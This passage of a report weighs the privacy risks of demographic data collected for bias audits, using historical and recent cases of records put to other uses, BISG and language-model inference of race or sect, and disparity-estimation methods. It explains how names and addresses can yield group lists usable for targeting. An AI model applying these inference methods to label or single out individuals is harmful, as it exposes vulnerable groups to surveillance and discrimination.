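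Seventeen states sued in March 2026, and on April 3 Judge Saylor blocked the survey for their public colleges. He thought the agency probably had authority to collect the data and refer suspicious patterns to investigators, since finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to count students by race. But he objected to the agency's "rushed and chaotic" process. The agency had dropped its usual expert review and ruled out a trial year solely to meet an unexplained deadline.

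The government was also expanding the survey while the President was trying to close the department. The states said the statistics agency had shrunk from about 100 people to 3. The government put the number at 13 and said that contractors were processing the data. Saylor found it "entirely unclear" whether the data would survive once the agency was gone, where they would be kept, and who would have access to them.

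Saylor left the privacy dispute undecided and based his order on the other harms, such as the work the survey imposed on colleges. The ruling therefore does not establish how small a count can safely be. He also ordered the states to keep the records covered by the survey until the lawsuit ends, because the government feared that colleges might destroy them. A similar order could require an institution to keep group labels it had planned to delete after an audit.

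On April 24 Saylor extended the injunction to more institutions, 178 colleges in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026). He chose not to suspend the survey nationwide, and it still applied to more than 2,000 four-year institutions outside the lawsuit, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

The Justice Department opened a review of Harvard's admissions in 2025 and demanded five years of data on applicants to the college, the law school and the medical school. ABC News' *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data* (2026) reports that this included each applicant's race and ethnicity, grades, test scores, essays, extracurricular activities and admission decision. Removing names would do little to hide applicants' identities, because a personal essay often identifies its writer. But the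 department has a reason to ask for complete files, since they might show whether a college treated two similar applicants differently, which counts by race can't do.

The department sued for the records, but Judge Myong Joun dismissed the case on November 2, 2026. He ruled that the department should first have told Harvard it was failing to comply and established that Harvard would not comply voluntarily. Joun expressly left open whether the government may seek applicant-level data and whether Harvard might eventually have to provide them, so the department could try again. The department's plan for risk-based enforcement would make results from the new survey a starting point for similar demands, although the Harvard review did not start from that survey.

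### Is this repurposing?

The answers to the three questions set out earlier differ even between records in the same case.

| Records | Did someone collect them to measure discrimination? | Did anyone seek or use them for another end? | Did harm to the people in them follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn's complaints, listening sessions and survey | Broadly yes, to learn about antisemitism | Disputed, since the EEOC was also investigating antisemitism | Fear, but no disclosure of contact details |
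| Penn's club and department lists | No | Yes, to find witnesses | Fear, but no disclosure of contact details |
| Nike's published workforce figures | Partly, and partly to publicize its progress | Disputed | None known |
| Nike's records of employment decisions | Mostly no, they are ordinary personnel records | Yes, to investigate Nike | None known |
| Admissions counts for ACTS | Partly | Disputed, and Saylor thought enforcement a proper use | None known |
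| Harvard's applicant files | No, Harvard used them to choose students | Yes, to investigate Harvard | None known |

The government says it has not changed the purpose of equality records. It argues that they exist to detect discrimination, that the law protects every race and religion, and that an agency looking for bias against white or Jewish people is doing its job. Saylor's reasoning about the survey supports this position. The EEOC also uses the same power on behalf of groups that bias audits are usually meant to protect. Law360's *EEOC Defends Subpoenas In Suit Over NM Native Bias Probe* describes the agency's demand for employment and applicant data from a New Mexico school board while investigating alleged discrimination against Native Americans. Anyone who wants that investigation to succeed has to accept that the agency can sometimes compel an employer to hand over records.

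The objectors focus on what people agreed to. An employee who attended a listening session was talking to the university, and may not have expected a federal investigator to get their home address as a result. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend that people consent to a named use for a limited time. By that standard, the investigator's use of the address is a new one, even if the investigator also opposes antisemitism. Much of the disagreement is about whether to describe the original purpose broadly, as "to detect discrimination", which covers nearly everything in the table, or narrowly, as "to help Penn understand its own campus", which covers very little of it.

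The claim that data was repurposed is weakest for Nike's figures, which the company had already made public. It is strongest for Penn's club lists, but those were not made to measure discrimination, so they are poor evidence against bias audits in particular. None of these cases shows an agency using audit data to harm the people it describes, but they do show how little prevented it. Penn's employees kept their details private because the university refused the EEOC's demand, appealed and won a pause four days before the deadline, and the EEOC then withdrew.

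An employer that asks applicants for their race or religion therefore can't honestly promise that the answers will be used only for a bias audit. It can promise not to use them for anything else itself, to delete them as soon as the law allows, and to challenge any demand for them in court. The form should tell applicants that a court could order the employer to disclose their answers.

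## Population registers, data breaches and face datasets put to new uses

Governments, thieves and companies have used demographic data in ways that the people it described never agreed to. None of the seven cases below involves data from a bias audit of an AI system. The photographs that IBM and Google gathered to make face recognition fairer come closest, and the wartime population registers are the least similar. The registers still matter to auditors, because an audit file that lists 750 people by name and demographic group holds the same kind of information on a smaller scale.

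### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a register of its whole population. H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes what happened to the register after Germany occupied the country.

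In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. People in Amsterdam filled in a form about their religion and that of their spouse and grandparents. Officials compared the answers with the population register and marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and a clip, according to *Surviving the Holocaust*. Almost everyone complied, and Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* counts 160,820 registrations by August. The SS officer in charge valued the close link with the ordinary register because that register kept up with changes of address.

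Jacobus Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who headed the registration office, adapted the system for the occupiers. He also designed an identity card whose number police could check against the registers, which exposed even very good forgeries. In 1942 he produced dot maps showing where Jews lived. The SS used the records, cards and maps to draw up transport lists, according to Kenyon College's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities*.

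About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson partly blame the population register. They note that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and the best explanation they can find is that many refugees had avoided registering. But people who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to hide. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006) points out that survival also varied widely within the country. A nationwide register can't explain that variation by itself. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) distinguishes the claim that registration was essential to the persecution from the claim that it was a useful aid. The transport lists are enough to establish that it was a useful aid.

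The occupiers inherited an accurate list of names and addresses and forced people to supply the group labels missing from the files. So a company can't protect its customers from a government like that just by never asking about religion. Existing labels would still save such a government time and identify people who, like the refugees, know better than to answer.

### The US census in 1942 and 1943

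The US Census Bureau helped the government act against Japanese Americans. In 1942 it gave the army tables from the 1940 census that counted people of Japanese ancestry block by block. In 1943 it gave the Secret Service a list of Japanese Americans' names.

The army used the Census Bureau's tables when it forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast from their homes and into camps. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, told LAist that the tables identified nobody but showed which blocks to go to. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has 1,000 members of a minority, and 800 of them live on 20 blocks with 100 residents each. Soldiers who search only those blocks visit 2% of the population and find 80% of the minority without knowing any names.

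Seltzer and Anderson call such tables mesodata, meaning counts for areas so small that officials can use the counts to direct field operations. Macrodata, such as a count for a whole state, are usually too coarse for that, while microdata are records of individuals. Whether a count is mesodata or macrodata depends on how people are spread out as well as on the size of the area. Officials may be able to act on a total for a small village, but not on one for a large city.

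The 1929 confidentiality statute protected only microdata. The Census Bureau could not show individual answers to outsiders or let anyone use them to a person's detriment. In *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer trace how that protection ended. In late 1939, after the bureau had repeatedly refused FBI requests, the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed a law giving themselves access. The census director, Austin, opposed it, and the administration dropped the idea, partly because it would have discouraged people from answering the 1940 census. Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began leading a campaign for access within days. Capt's first bill stalled in the House and an attempt at an executive order failed, but he got the change into the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, after people had already answered the census under the bureau's promise of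 confidentiality.

In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked the Census Bureau for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau supplied them within seven days, as Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports. The list included each person's age, sex, citizenship and occupation, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, but the threat was 17 months old and the man who had made it was in hospital with schizophrenia.

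The bureau denied for decades that it had released names. Anderson and Seltzer found proof in its parent department's files that it had. Because the reply came quickly, Seltzer suspects that such requests were routine, but the files contain no sign of similar lists for other areas. When they published their findings in 2007, they had not yet established whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list. Most of the known harm therefore involved the tables, which would have been just as useful to the army if the law protecting names had never changed. A federal commission later concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal, and blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

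Officials had broken a similar promise before. President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census assured people that answering could not harm them. During the First World War, officials used the answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, arguing that the proclamation lacked the force of law (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). The 1929 statute did have the force of law, but Congress later changed it.

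After the September 11 attacks, the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by zip code. The department said it wanted to know which languages airport signs should use, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call absurd. A bureau official replied that the figures were already public. That may be true, but the block tables show that even public counts without names can be dangerous.

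### London's map of rough sleepers

Outreach workers in London use a database called CHAIN to record the people they find sleeping on the streets, so that different charities can help the same person. In 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, asked to use it for immigration enforcement. The Greater London Authority (GLA), the mayor's administration, refused to open the database but offered a map of "non identifiable data", according to emails it released. GLA staff hoped the map would help the Home Office choose its priorities.

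Users could filter the map by nationality, drug use, alcohol use and mental health. The Greater London Authority (GLA) later said that the Home Office could see only counts by ward, a district of a few thousand people or more. But in February 2017 a GLA officer asked for a separate version that would show the Home Office only these counts, which suggests that the Home Office's existing login may have shown more. There was no written agreement, and when asked for any privacy or equality assessment of the tool, the GLA (2017) answered "N/A".

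Liberty (2017), the human rights organization that exposed the arrangement, reported that the Home Office had access for six months from September 2016, but the emails show an immigration inspector trying out the map in December 2015. The Home Office's computers had trouble running the map, and by January 2017 an official had given up and asked for a simple snapshot by nationality. The GLA sent one from October covering people from Central and Eastern Europe. The official called it "spot-on" but out of date, and said that current reports would "help direct" enforcement. Outreach managers objected when they learned the Home Office had access, and the GLA withdrew it in February.

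At the time, the Home Office was detaining and removing European citizens for sleeping rough, which it treated as an abuse of their right to live in the UK. *Gureckis v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Lang, 2017) outlines three men's cases. Officers found one during a joint operation with police and outreach workers, another in a public toilet after a tip, and the third in a tent on a roundabout. Lang quashed the policy in December 2017 as unlawful and discriminatory (summarized in Brick Court Chambers, *Administrative Court quashes Government policy of deporting EU nationals*, 2017).

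The harm to these men is well documented, but its link to the data isn't, because her outline of the three cases doesn't mention the map. In 2018 the regulator found a more direct route, concluding that St Mungo's, a homelessness charity, had probably reported some migrant rough sleepers to the Home Office during 2017. The charity said it had done so when people wanted to go home, and the regulator found no breach of data protection rules, according to Privacy International's *UK's St Mungo's homelessness charity helped immigration authorities deport migrant rough sleepers*.

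This is the clearest recent example of an institution protecting names while sharing locations, which were nearly as useful. The GLA took the distinction seriously, and had also refused the police and the health service access to the database. But immigration officers looking for Eastern Europeans on the street only needed to know where to go.

### The thefts at New York University and Columbia

On March 22, 2025, a hacker replaced New York University's homepage with three charts and links to four data files. The hacker claimed the charts showed the average SAT scores, ACT scores and grades of students admitted for 2024–25, by race. In the charts, Asian and white students had higher averages than Black and Hispanic students. According to the student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), the hacker presented this as proof that NYU still practiced affirmative action after the Supreme Court's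 2023 ruling.

The files, unlike the charts, exposed individual applicants. They covered more than 3 million applicants going back to at least 1978 and included names, hometowns, grades, family details and citizenship status, according to a later report in Washington Square News. The hacker claimed to have removed identifying information but had done it badly. The Record's *Hacker defaces NYU website, exposing admissions data on 1 million students* gives a lower count of more than a million people affected.

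This misuse resembled a bias audit more than the other cases did, because the hacker took group labels, computed a disparity and published it. But the comparison can't support the accusation. Suppose a university ignores race and admits everyone who scores at least 1400. If half the admitted students in one group scored 1450 and half scored 1550, their average is 1500. If four-fifths of the admitted students in another group scored 1450 and the rest scored 1550, their average is 1470. The 30-point gap comes from who applied, not from the admissions rule. Testing the accusation would require applicants' complete files, as with Harvard.

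A few months later, a hacker took admissions records from Columbia and told Bloomberg News that the aim was again to find out whether the university still considered race. Columbia said nearly 870,000 people were affected. In July 2025, The New York Times used the stolen data to report that Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, had ticked both "Asian" and "Black or African American" when he applied in 2009. Mamdani, who was born in Uganda to a family of Indian descent, said that no box on the form fitted him and that he had been trying to convey his whole background.

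Columbia had rejected Mamdani, so it had little reason to keep his answer linked to his identity 16 years later. He had given it as a teenager on a form with coarse categories, and political opponents used it to accuse him of dishonesty. Anyone with the files can also look up how the other applicants described themselves, though most of them will never run for office. Universities ask about race partly to monitor their own admissions, so these thefts are closer to the misuse of equality records than the wartime cases are. However, the data had nothing to do with testing an AI system, and the universities had many other uses for them.

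### Photographs gathered to make face recognition fairer

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three companies' software for guessing gender from a photograph. IBM's product was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The audit used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries. IBM later used about a million photographs, mostly of people who were not public figures, to try to help researchers fix such gaps.

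IBM released this collection, Diversity in Faces, in January 2019. It took the pictures from a set Yahoo had compiled from its photo-sharing site Flickr, where the photographers had licensed them for reuse. IBM added facial measurements and estimates of skin color, age and gender, and offered the collection to outside researchers. The photographers' licenses covered copyright, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to this use. NBC News found in March 2019 that it was almost impossible for photographers who objected to get their pictures removed, because IBM required links to the images but had not published a list of whose images it held.

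Two Illinois residents sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy law, which requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2020. The residents also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the collection. Both companies won in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

Google paid people directly for face scans, but that did not solve the consent problem. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that workers hired through a staffing agency had offered $5 gift cards for the scans and had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. Some workers said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording and to describe the task as a game. Google said it wanted its phones' face unlock feature to work for everyone. It suspended the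 collection and began an investigation. Five dollars is worth far more to someone sleeping on the street than to the job seekers in the European survey, who were also swayed by that amount.

Both companies were trying to solve a real problem. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, and held him for about 30 hours after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Software trained and tested on too few dark-skinned faces will make more mistakes of that kind, and the people harmed by them don't consent either. More accurate software would have spared Williams, but it would also make it easier for police to track Black people who have done nothing wrong, so someone might reasonably refuse to contribute a photograph even to a well-run project.

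The IBM and Google cases show that a company can use fairness as a reason to collect far more data than an audit requires, from people in a weak position to refuse. They are poor evidence that data collected for fairness later get misused, because IBM repurposed ordinary photographs to improve fairness, and Google's contractors misled people when they collected the data.

### Names, age and changes of control

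| Case | What the later user obtained | What had changed since collection |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | Names and addresses, then compulsory group labels | A foreign occupier had taken over |
| US census, 1942 | Counts by city block | The country was at war |
| US census, 1943 | Names, addresses and personal details | A new director had helped repeal the protection |
| London rough sleepers | Counts by area and nationality | The Home Office wanted to remove the people counted |
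| NYU and Columbia | Named files, some of them decades old | A thief had copied them |
| Diversity in Faces | Recognizable photographs | The images had passed from Flickr users to Yahoo and then IBM |

Google's collection isn't in the table because its problem arose at the start. The records in four of the six rows identified individuals. Early deletion would have helped most with the university files, because nobody could have stolen Mamdani's answer in 2025 if Columbia had erased it after rejecting him. Officials have long understood this. Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, reportedly answered "You do, and I'll burn them first" when a congressional committee in the 1920s threatened to subpoena car manufacturers' confidential returns.

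Deletion would have done little about the block tables or the London snapshot, which were useful because they were recent and local. The employer with 750 applicants could make the same mistake in a conscientious audit report. If it broke its applicants down by district to show why the selection rates differed, the report would show that group B makes up 60% of the applicants from one district and 20% of those from everywhere else, and anyone looking for members of group B could use those figures to decide where to search first.

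## Inferring race from names and addresses

An auditor who can't ask people for their race can estimate it from their names and addresses. LinkedIn, for instance, has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*). The usual method in the US is BISG, which turns a surname and a location into a probability for each racial group. Health researchers developed it, and people now also use it to study lending and voting.

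### How BISG works

BISG combines two census tables. One shows how people with each surname describe their race. In the 2020 census, for example, 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). The other shows what share of each racial group's national population lives in each small area, such as a zip code or a city block. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two:

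Pr(r | s, g) ∝ Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r)

Here r is the racial group, s the surname and g the area. Pr(r | s) is the probability that someone with that surname belongs to the group, and Pr(g | r) is the probability that a member of the group lives in that area. The auditor multiplies these two probabilities for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

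Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 others.

| Group | Surname | Area, per 100,000 of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 60 | 17% |
| Black | 35% | 8 | 280 | 80% |
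| Other | 5% | 2 | 10 | 3% |

The surname alone suggests that this person is White. Once the address is included, the person is more likely to be Black than White, because a Black American is eight times as likely as a White American to live there.

Pr(g | r) is the proportion of an entire racial group that lives in the area, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. It is easy to confuse with the area's racial makeup. If the country had 200 million White people, 40 million Black people and 60 million others, this area would have 2,000 White residents, 3,200 Black residents and 1,200 others, making it 31% White and 50% Black. Multiplying the surname percentages by the area's percentages would give 50% White and 47% Black, which is wrong because it counts the country's White majority twice, once in the area's makeup and once in the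 surname table.

BISG also assumes that surname and location are independent within each racial group. To estimate the probability that someone is Black, for example, it uses the share of all Black people who live in that person's area, while the exact calculation would use the share of Black people with that person's surname who live there. Badrinarayanan and colleagues show how the assumption can fail with the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown.

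A later version, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), multiplies by a third number, the share of each group with the person's first name. If 3 in 10,000 White people, 1 in 10,000 Black people and 2 in 10,000 others have this person's first name, the products become 180, 280 and 20, and the probability that the person is Black falls from 80% to 58%. BIFSG also requires first names to be independent of surname and location within each group. In a test on 279,000 mortgage applications, adding first names modestly raised the correlation between the estimates and self-reported race, from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025, *STRATA*).

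The Census Bureau publishes its name tables for free. In April 2026 it released its first data on first names since 1990, broken down by race. The full files, on its page *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), cover every name that at least 100 people had, a total of 156,621 surnames and 53,615 first names. For people with rarer surnames, some BISG software uses the address alone and some gives no estimate.

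### How often it is wrong

Florida and North Carolina record voters' self-reported race, so researchers can check estimates against it. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) used a version of BISG that included party registration to assign each Florida voter the most likely racial label. The label was wrong for 15.1% of voters, a figure that the STRATA paper repeats. Labeling every voter White would have been wrong for about 35%.

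The overall rate looks good mainly because most of these voters are White. BISG mislabeled a third of Florida's Black voters and nearly half of its Asian voters.

| Self-reported group | Mislabeled by BISG (Florida) | Mislabeled by STRATA (Florida, Georgia and North Carolina) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Black | 33.5% | 20.3% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 29.4% |

Argyle and Barber also found that the errors for Black voters depended heavily on where they lived. In neighborhoods with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, BISG mislabeled about half of them. In the wealthiest neighborhoods it mislabeled nearly all of them, mostly as White.

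Suppose someone with the surname in the example above lives in an affluent area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 White Americans, 1 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 3 in every 100,000 others. The products are now 240, 35 and 15, so the person is 83% likely to be White and 12% likely to be Black. Even if those probabilities are accurate for people with that surname in that area, an auditor who picks the most likely label will classify all of them as White, including those who are Black. Many Black and White Americans share surnames such as Brown and Johnson, so the address often decides the result. Hispanic and Asian surnames tend to be more distinctive.

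STRATA is a commercial alternative meant to reduce this problem. A neural network reads the name letter by letter and combines it with 13 census figures on the neighborhood's population, racial makeup and income. A second model then corrects the first one's output. Chalavadi and colleagues trained STRATA on voter records from three states and on a national file of pandemic loans to small businesses, then tested it on 981,288 voters who were not in the training data. It labeled 17.8% of the non-White voters as White, compared with 28.0% for BISG, and classified 88.8% of all voters correctly.

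That is a real improvement, though smaller than the company first claimed. An earlier version of the paper put BISG's figure at 41.8%, which Chalavadi and colleagues retracted because it came from a different experiment. The two columns in the table above also come from different sets of voters, so they are only roughly comparable. STRATA's only category for Native American and Alaska Native voters is a catch-all "Other", and it correctly placed just 3.4% of them there.

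### Women who took a husband's surname

Most married women in the US take their husband's surname, so BISG may be estimating the husband's race instead of theirs. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect using more than 38 million voters in six southern states that record race. The first-name version of BISG correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. The gap was much smaller among White voters, and the method was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

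To test whether surnames were responsible, Dasanaike used North Carolina's voter files from 2005 to 2026, which show some women's surnames before they changed them. One comparison looked at women who now shared a surname with a man of another race at the same address. Using their current surnames, the method correctly identified the race of 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women. Using their earlier surnames, it correctly identified 50.6% and 40.1%. Among women living with a man of their own race, using the earlier surname did not improve accuracy.

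Marriage explains only part of the gap. When Dasanaike left out women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the difference between Asian men and women fell from 9.6 percentage points to 4.9. Dasanaike had to infer who was a couple from addresses, ages and household size, which will have produced some mistakes.

An employer auditing a hiring model could reduce these errors by asking women for their previous surnames. But that means collecting more personal information, some of it about marriages, to improve a method whose main attraction is that it needs no new data.

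The same problem arises with addresses in Lebanon, where married women keep their surnames but vote where their husband's family is registered. A method that combined names with localities correctly identified the religious sect of 88.6% of women registered with their own sect, but only 29.4% of those registered with another. Using names alone raised the second figure to 52.0%.

### Language models and photographs

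A language model can guess someone's race from a name without any census table. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters and asked for one racial category per voter. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, classified 83.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that used first and middle names as well as surnames. The difference was largest for Black voters, at 81.7% against 67.0%. BISG did slightly better for White voters.

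The sample contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so these figures can't be compared with STRATA's 88.8%, which came from a mostly White population. Gemini also needed little information, which matters more for surveillance. It still classified 82.8% of the Florida voters correctly without their county.

Of the 35 models in the October 2026 study, 30 did better than ordinary BISG in all four states tested. Eleven of these were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without sending names to an outside company. That protects the people named from one kind of exposure, but it also means no company can see or block misuse. Most of these models are large, but Dasanaike also trained one small enough to run on an ordinary computer. After training on about 1,200 names that Gemini had labeled, its accuracy in Florida rose from 7.3% to 75.7%.

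Language models can also infer membership in groups that BISG's census tables don't cover. Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 66.5% of Lebanese voters in a sample divided equally among seven sects, where random guessing would get 14%. Its accuracy was 97.2% for Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, and 34.2% for Greek Catholics, who don't. In India, it used names to classify 131 legislators as Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe with 99.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 57.7% when it had to choose among four caste categories for village council heads in Rajasthan.

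In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) use a language model differently, to list names typical of each group. A statistical method then turns the lists into probabilities by comparing where similar names are common with where each group lives. The results were comparable to BISG's on US voter files. The approach also worked on the 1900 census, which counted Chinese and Japanese residents separately, and on Lebanon's voter register.

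This matters for cases like the University of Pennsylvania's, where the employer had no list of its Jewish staff. People have long used name lists to make one, and Chasalow and colleagues cite a 1983 list of distinctive American Jewish surnames. Neither study tested how well a language model identifies American Jews, many of whom share surnames with people who aren't Jewish.

Race can also be inferred from photographs. Lee and Velez (2025), in *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale*, combined photographs of local elected officials in the US with their names. Dasanaike (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that this method classified 88.8% of the officials correctly, compared with 84.5% for BISG. When Dasanaike gave Gemini only the names and cities of 1,000 of these officials, it classified 90.4% correctly. A photograph may therefore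 add little when the name is available. The greater danger is that photographs could be used to label people whose names are unknown, such as those in a crowd.

### Facebook's ethnic-affinity categories

Facebook inferred users' ethnicity from their online activity and let advertisers exclude people on that basis. It assigned users to an "ethnic affinity" group based on their interests, without asking for their race, according to Mic's *Facebook lets advertisers target you by race*. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* describes how journalists in 2016 bought an advertisement aimed at house hunters that excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Federal law prohibits housing advertisements that exclude people by race.

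Facebook replied that its policies banned discriminatory targeting and that ethnic affinity was not the same as race, according to The Root's *Facebook's Ad-Targeting System Allows Exclusion by Race*. The distinction is accurate but would not help a Black house hunter who never saw the advertisement. A White user whom Facebook had put in the wrong group would not have seen it either.

Facebook later said it could detect and block such advertisements. In November 2017 ProPublica reported that it had again bought discriminatory housing advertisements and that they had passed Facebook's review. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, wrote to the Congressional Black Caucus that Facebook was disabling the option to exclude these groups until it could better prevent misuse (quoted in Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017)).

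Even with the option removed, advertisers still had ways to target users by race. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* describes two other tools. One lets an advertiser upload a list of people it already has data on, and the other finds Facebook users who resemble the people on that list. An advertiser could use BISG to choose the names for the list without mentioning race to Facebook.

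Facebook's advertising categories are the clearest documented case of a company inferring ethnicity and letting others use it to exclude people. Facebook made the categories to sell advertising, so this isn't a case of audit data being repurposed. ProPublica's advertisements were tests, so they don't show how many landlords excluded people this way or how many people missed out on a home.

LinkedIn considered a similar method for its bias audits that would estimate members' demographic groups from the affiliations they expressed on the site. Badrinarayanan and colleagues write that the company rejected the idea because it did not want to assign a race to anyone, and because affiliations are not a reliable guide to a person's background.

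### Why inference does not avoid the surveillance problem

BISG lets auditors estimate people's race without asking for it, but many others, including employers, lenders and shops, also have names and addresses and could make the same estimates. California doesn't ask voters for their race, yet *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) estimated it for voters in Los Angeles from their names and census areas. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had to make people fill in a form about their grandparents to identify Jews, whereas a government with a modern population register could start with estimates from names and addresses, without asking anyone.

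The resulting list would contain many errors. At the rates Argyle and Barber found, 100,000 Florida voters would include 13,800 Black voters, and BISG would label about 9,200 of them correctly. It would also label about 2,500 other people Black. So a fifth of the names on the list would be wrong, and a third of the Black voters would be missing from it.

That is a poor basis for deciding how to treat any one person, and Chalavadi and colleagues call it "reckless" to use even STRATA that way. But someone who wants to harass the group may not mind the errors, and could also target only the people with the highest estimated probabilities. If the probabilities are accurate, at least 90% of the people with one above 90% belong to the group, so a harasser could use them as labels.

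BISG's errors also protect some people more than others. It tends to miss Black residents of wealthy, mostly White neighborhoods and identifies those in segregated neighborhoods more reliably. People wrongly included on a list may never find out, so they can't correct it.

Inference also does not require anyone's permission. In the earlier survey example, 330 of the 750 applicants did not answer the question about their group. BISG would still give most of them a label, including those who left the question blank on purpose. LinkedIn lets members opt out of having their data used for these estimates, but this gives a choice only to members who know about the setting. A later section discusses whether European law treats inferred labels as sensitive data.

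The best argument for inference is that an auditor can run it on data the company already has and then delete the results. LinkedIn calculates its estimates afresh for each test, never stores them on disk, and keeps only aggregate results, so there are no estimated labels to steal or subpoena afterwards. A thief might still find the names and addresses and run BISG on them, but could have done so without the audit. An audit run this way therefore adds little risk, whereas saving the estimates next to people's names creates a list that others could take.

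This makes inference safer than keeping a file of self-reported answers, as long as the auditor deletes the estimates. But inference is less accurate, and mislabeling people can shrink or distort the disparity that the audit is meant to measure. For some groups, it is too inaccurate to use. An employer that wants to know whether its model is fair to Native American applicants would learn almost nothing from names and addresses, and would have to ask applicants their race.

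## Estimating disparities from uncertain group labels

BISG gives an auditor the probability that each person belongs to each group. Auditors commonly use one of three methods to estimate disparities between groups from these probabilities. They can assign each person to the most likely group, weight each person by the probabilities, or regress the outcome on the probability of belonging to a group, fitting a line that shows how the outcome changes as that probability rises. These methods can produce very different estimates from the same data.

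Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from group A and 60% of those from group B. It has 1,000 applicants in Eastside, where 80% belong to group B, and 1,000 in Westside, where 20% do. The auditor knows the share of each group in each neighborhood and every applicant's address, but not which group any applicant belongs to. The auditor therefore assigns each Eastside applicant an 80% probability of belonging to group B and each Westside applicant a 20% probability. The lender approves 640 people in Eastside (160 from group A and 480 from group B) and 760 in Westside (640 from group A and 120 from group B).

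If an auditor assigns everyone in Eastside to group B and everyone in Westside to group A, the measured approval rates are 64% for group B and 76% for group A. The gap is 12 percentage points instead of the true 20, because a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other.

Weighting, which LinkedIn uses, counts each Eastside applicant as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 of a person in group A. The estimated approval rate for group B is

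Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is applicant i's probability of belonging to group B, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it didn't. That comes to (0.8 × 640 + 0.2 × 760) / 1,000, or 66.4%. The same calculation for group A gives 73.6%, so the gap is 7.2 points. Weighting looks more careful than assignment, but here it does worse. It treats everyone in Eastside as having had the same 64% chance of approval, when the chance was really 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

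Regression gives the right answer, a gap of 20 points. The approval rate falls by 12 points, from 76% to 64%, as the probability of belonging to group B rises by 60 points, from 20% to 80%. At that rate, it falls by 20 points as the probability rises from 0% to 100%.

Estimating group membership could change whether the lender appears to discriminate. The true ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold used in US employment. Assignment gives 0.84 and weighting gives 0.90, both above the threshold.

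### When approval also depends on the area

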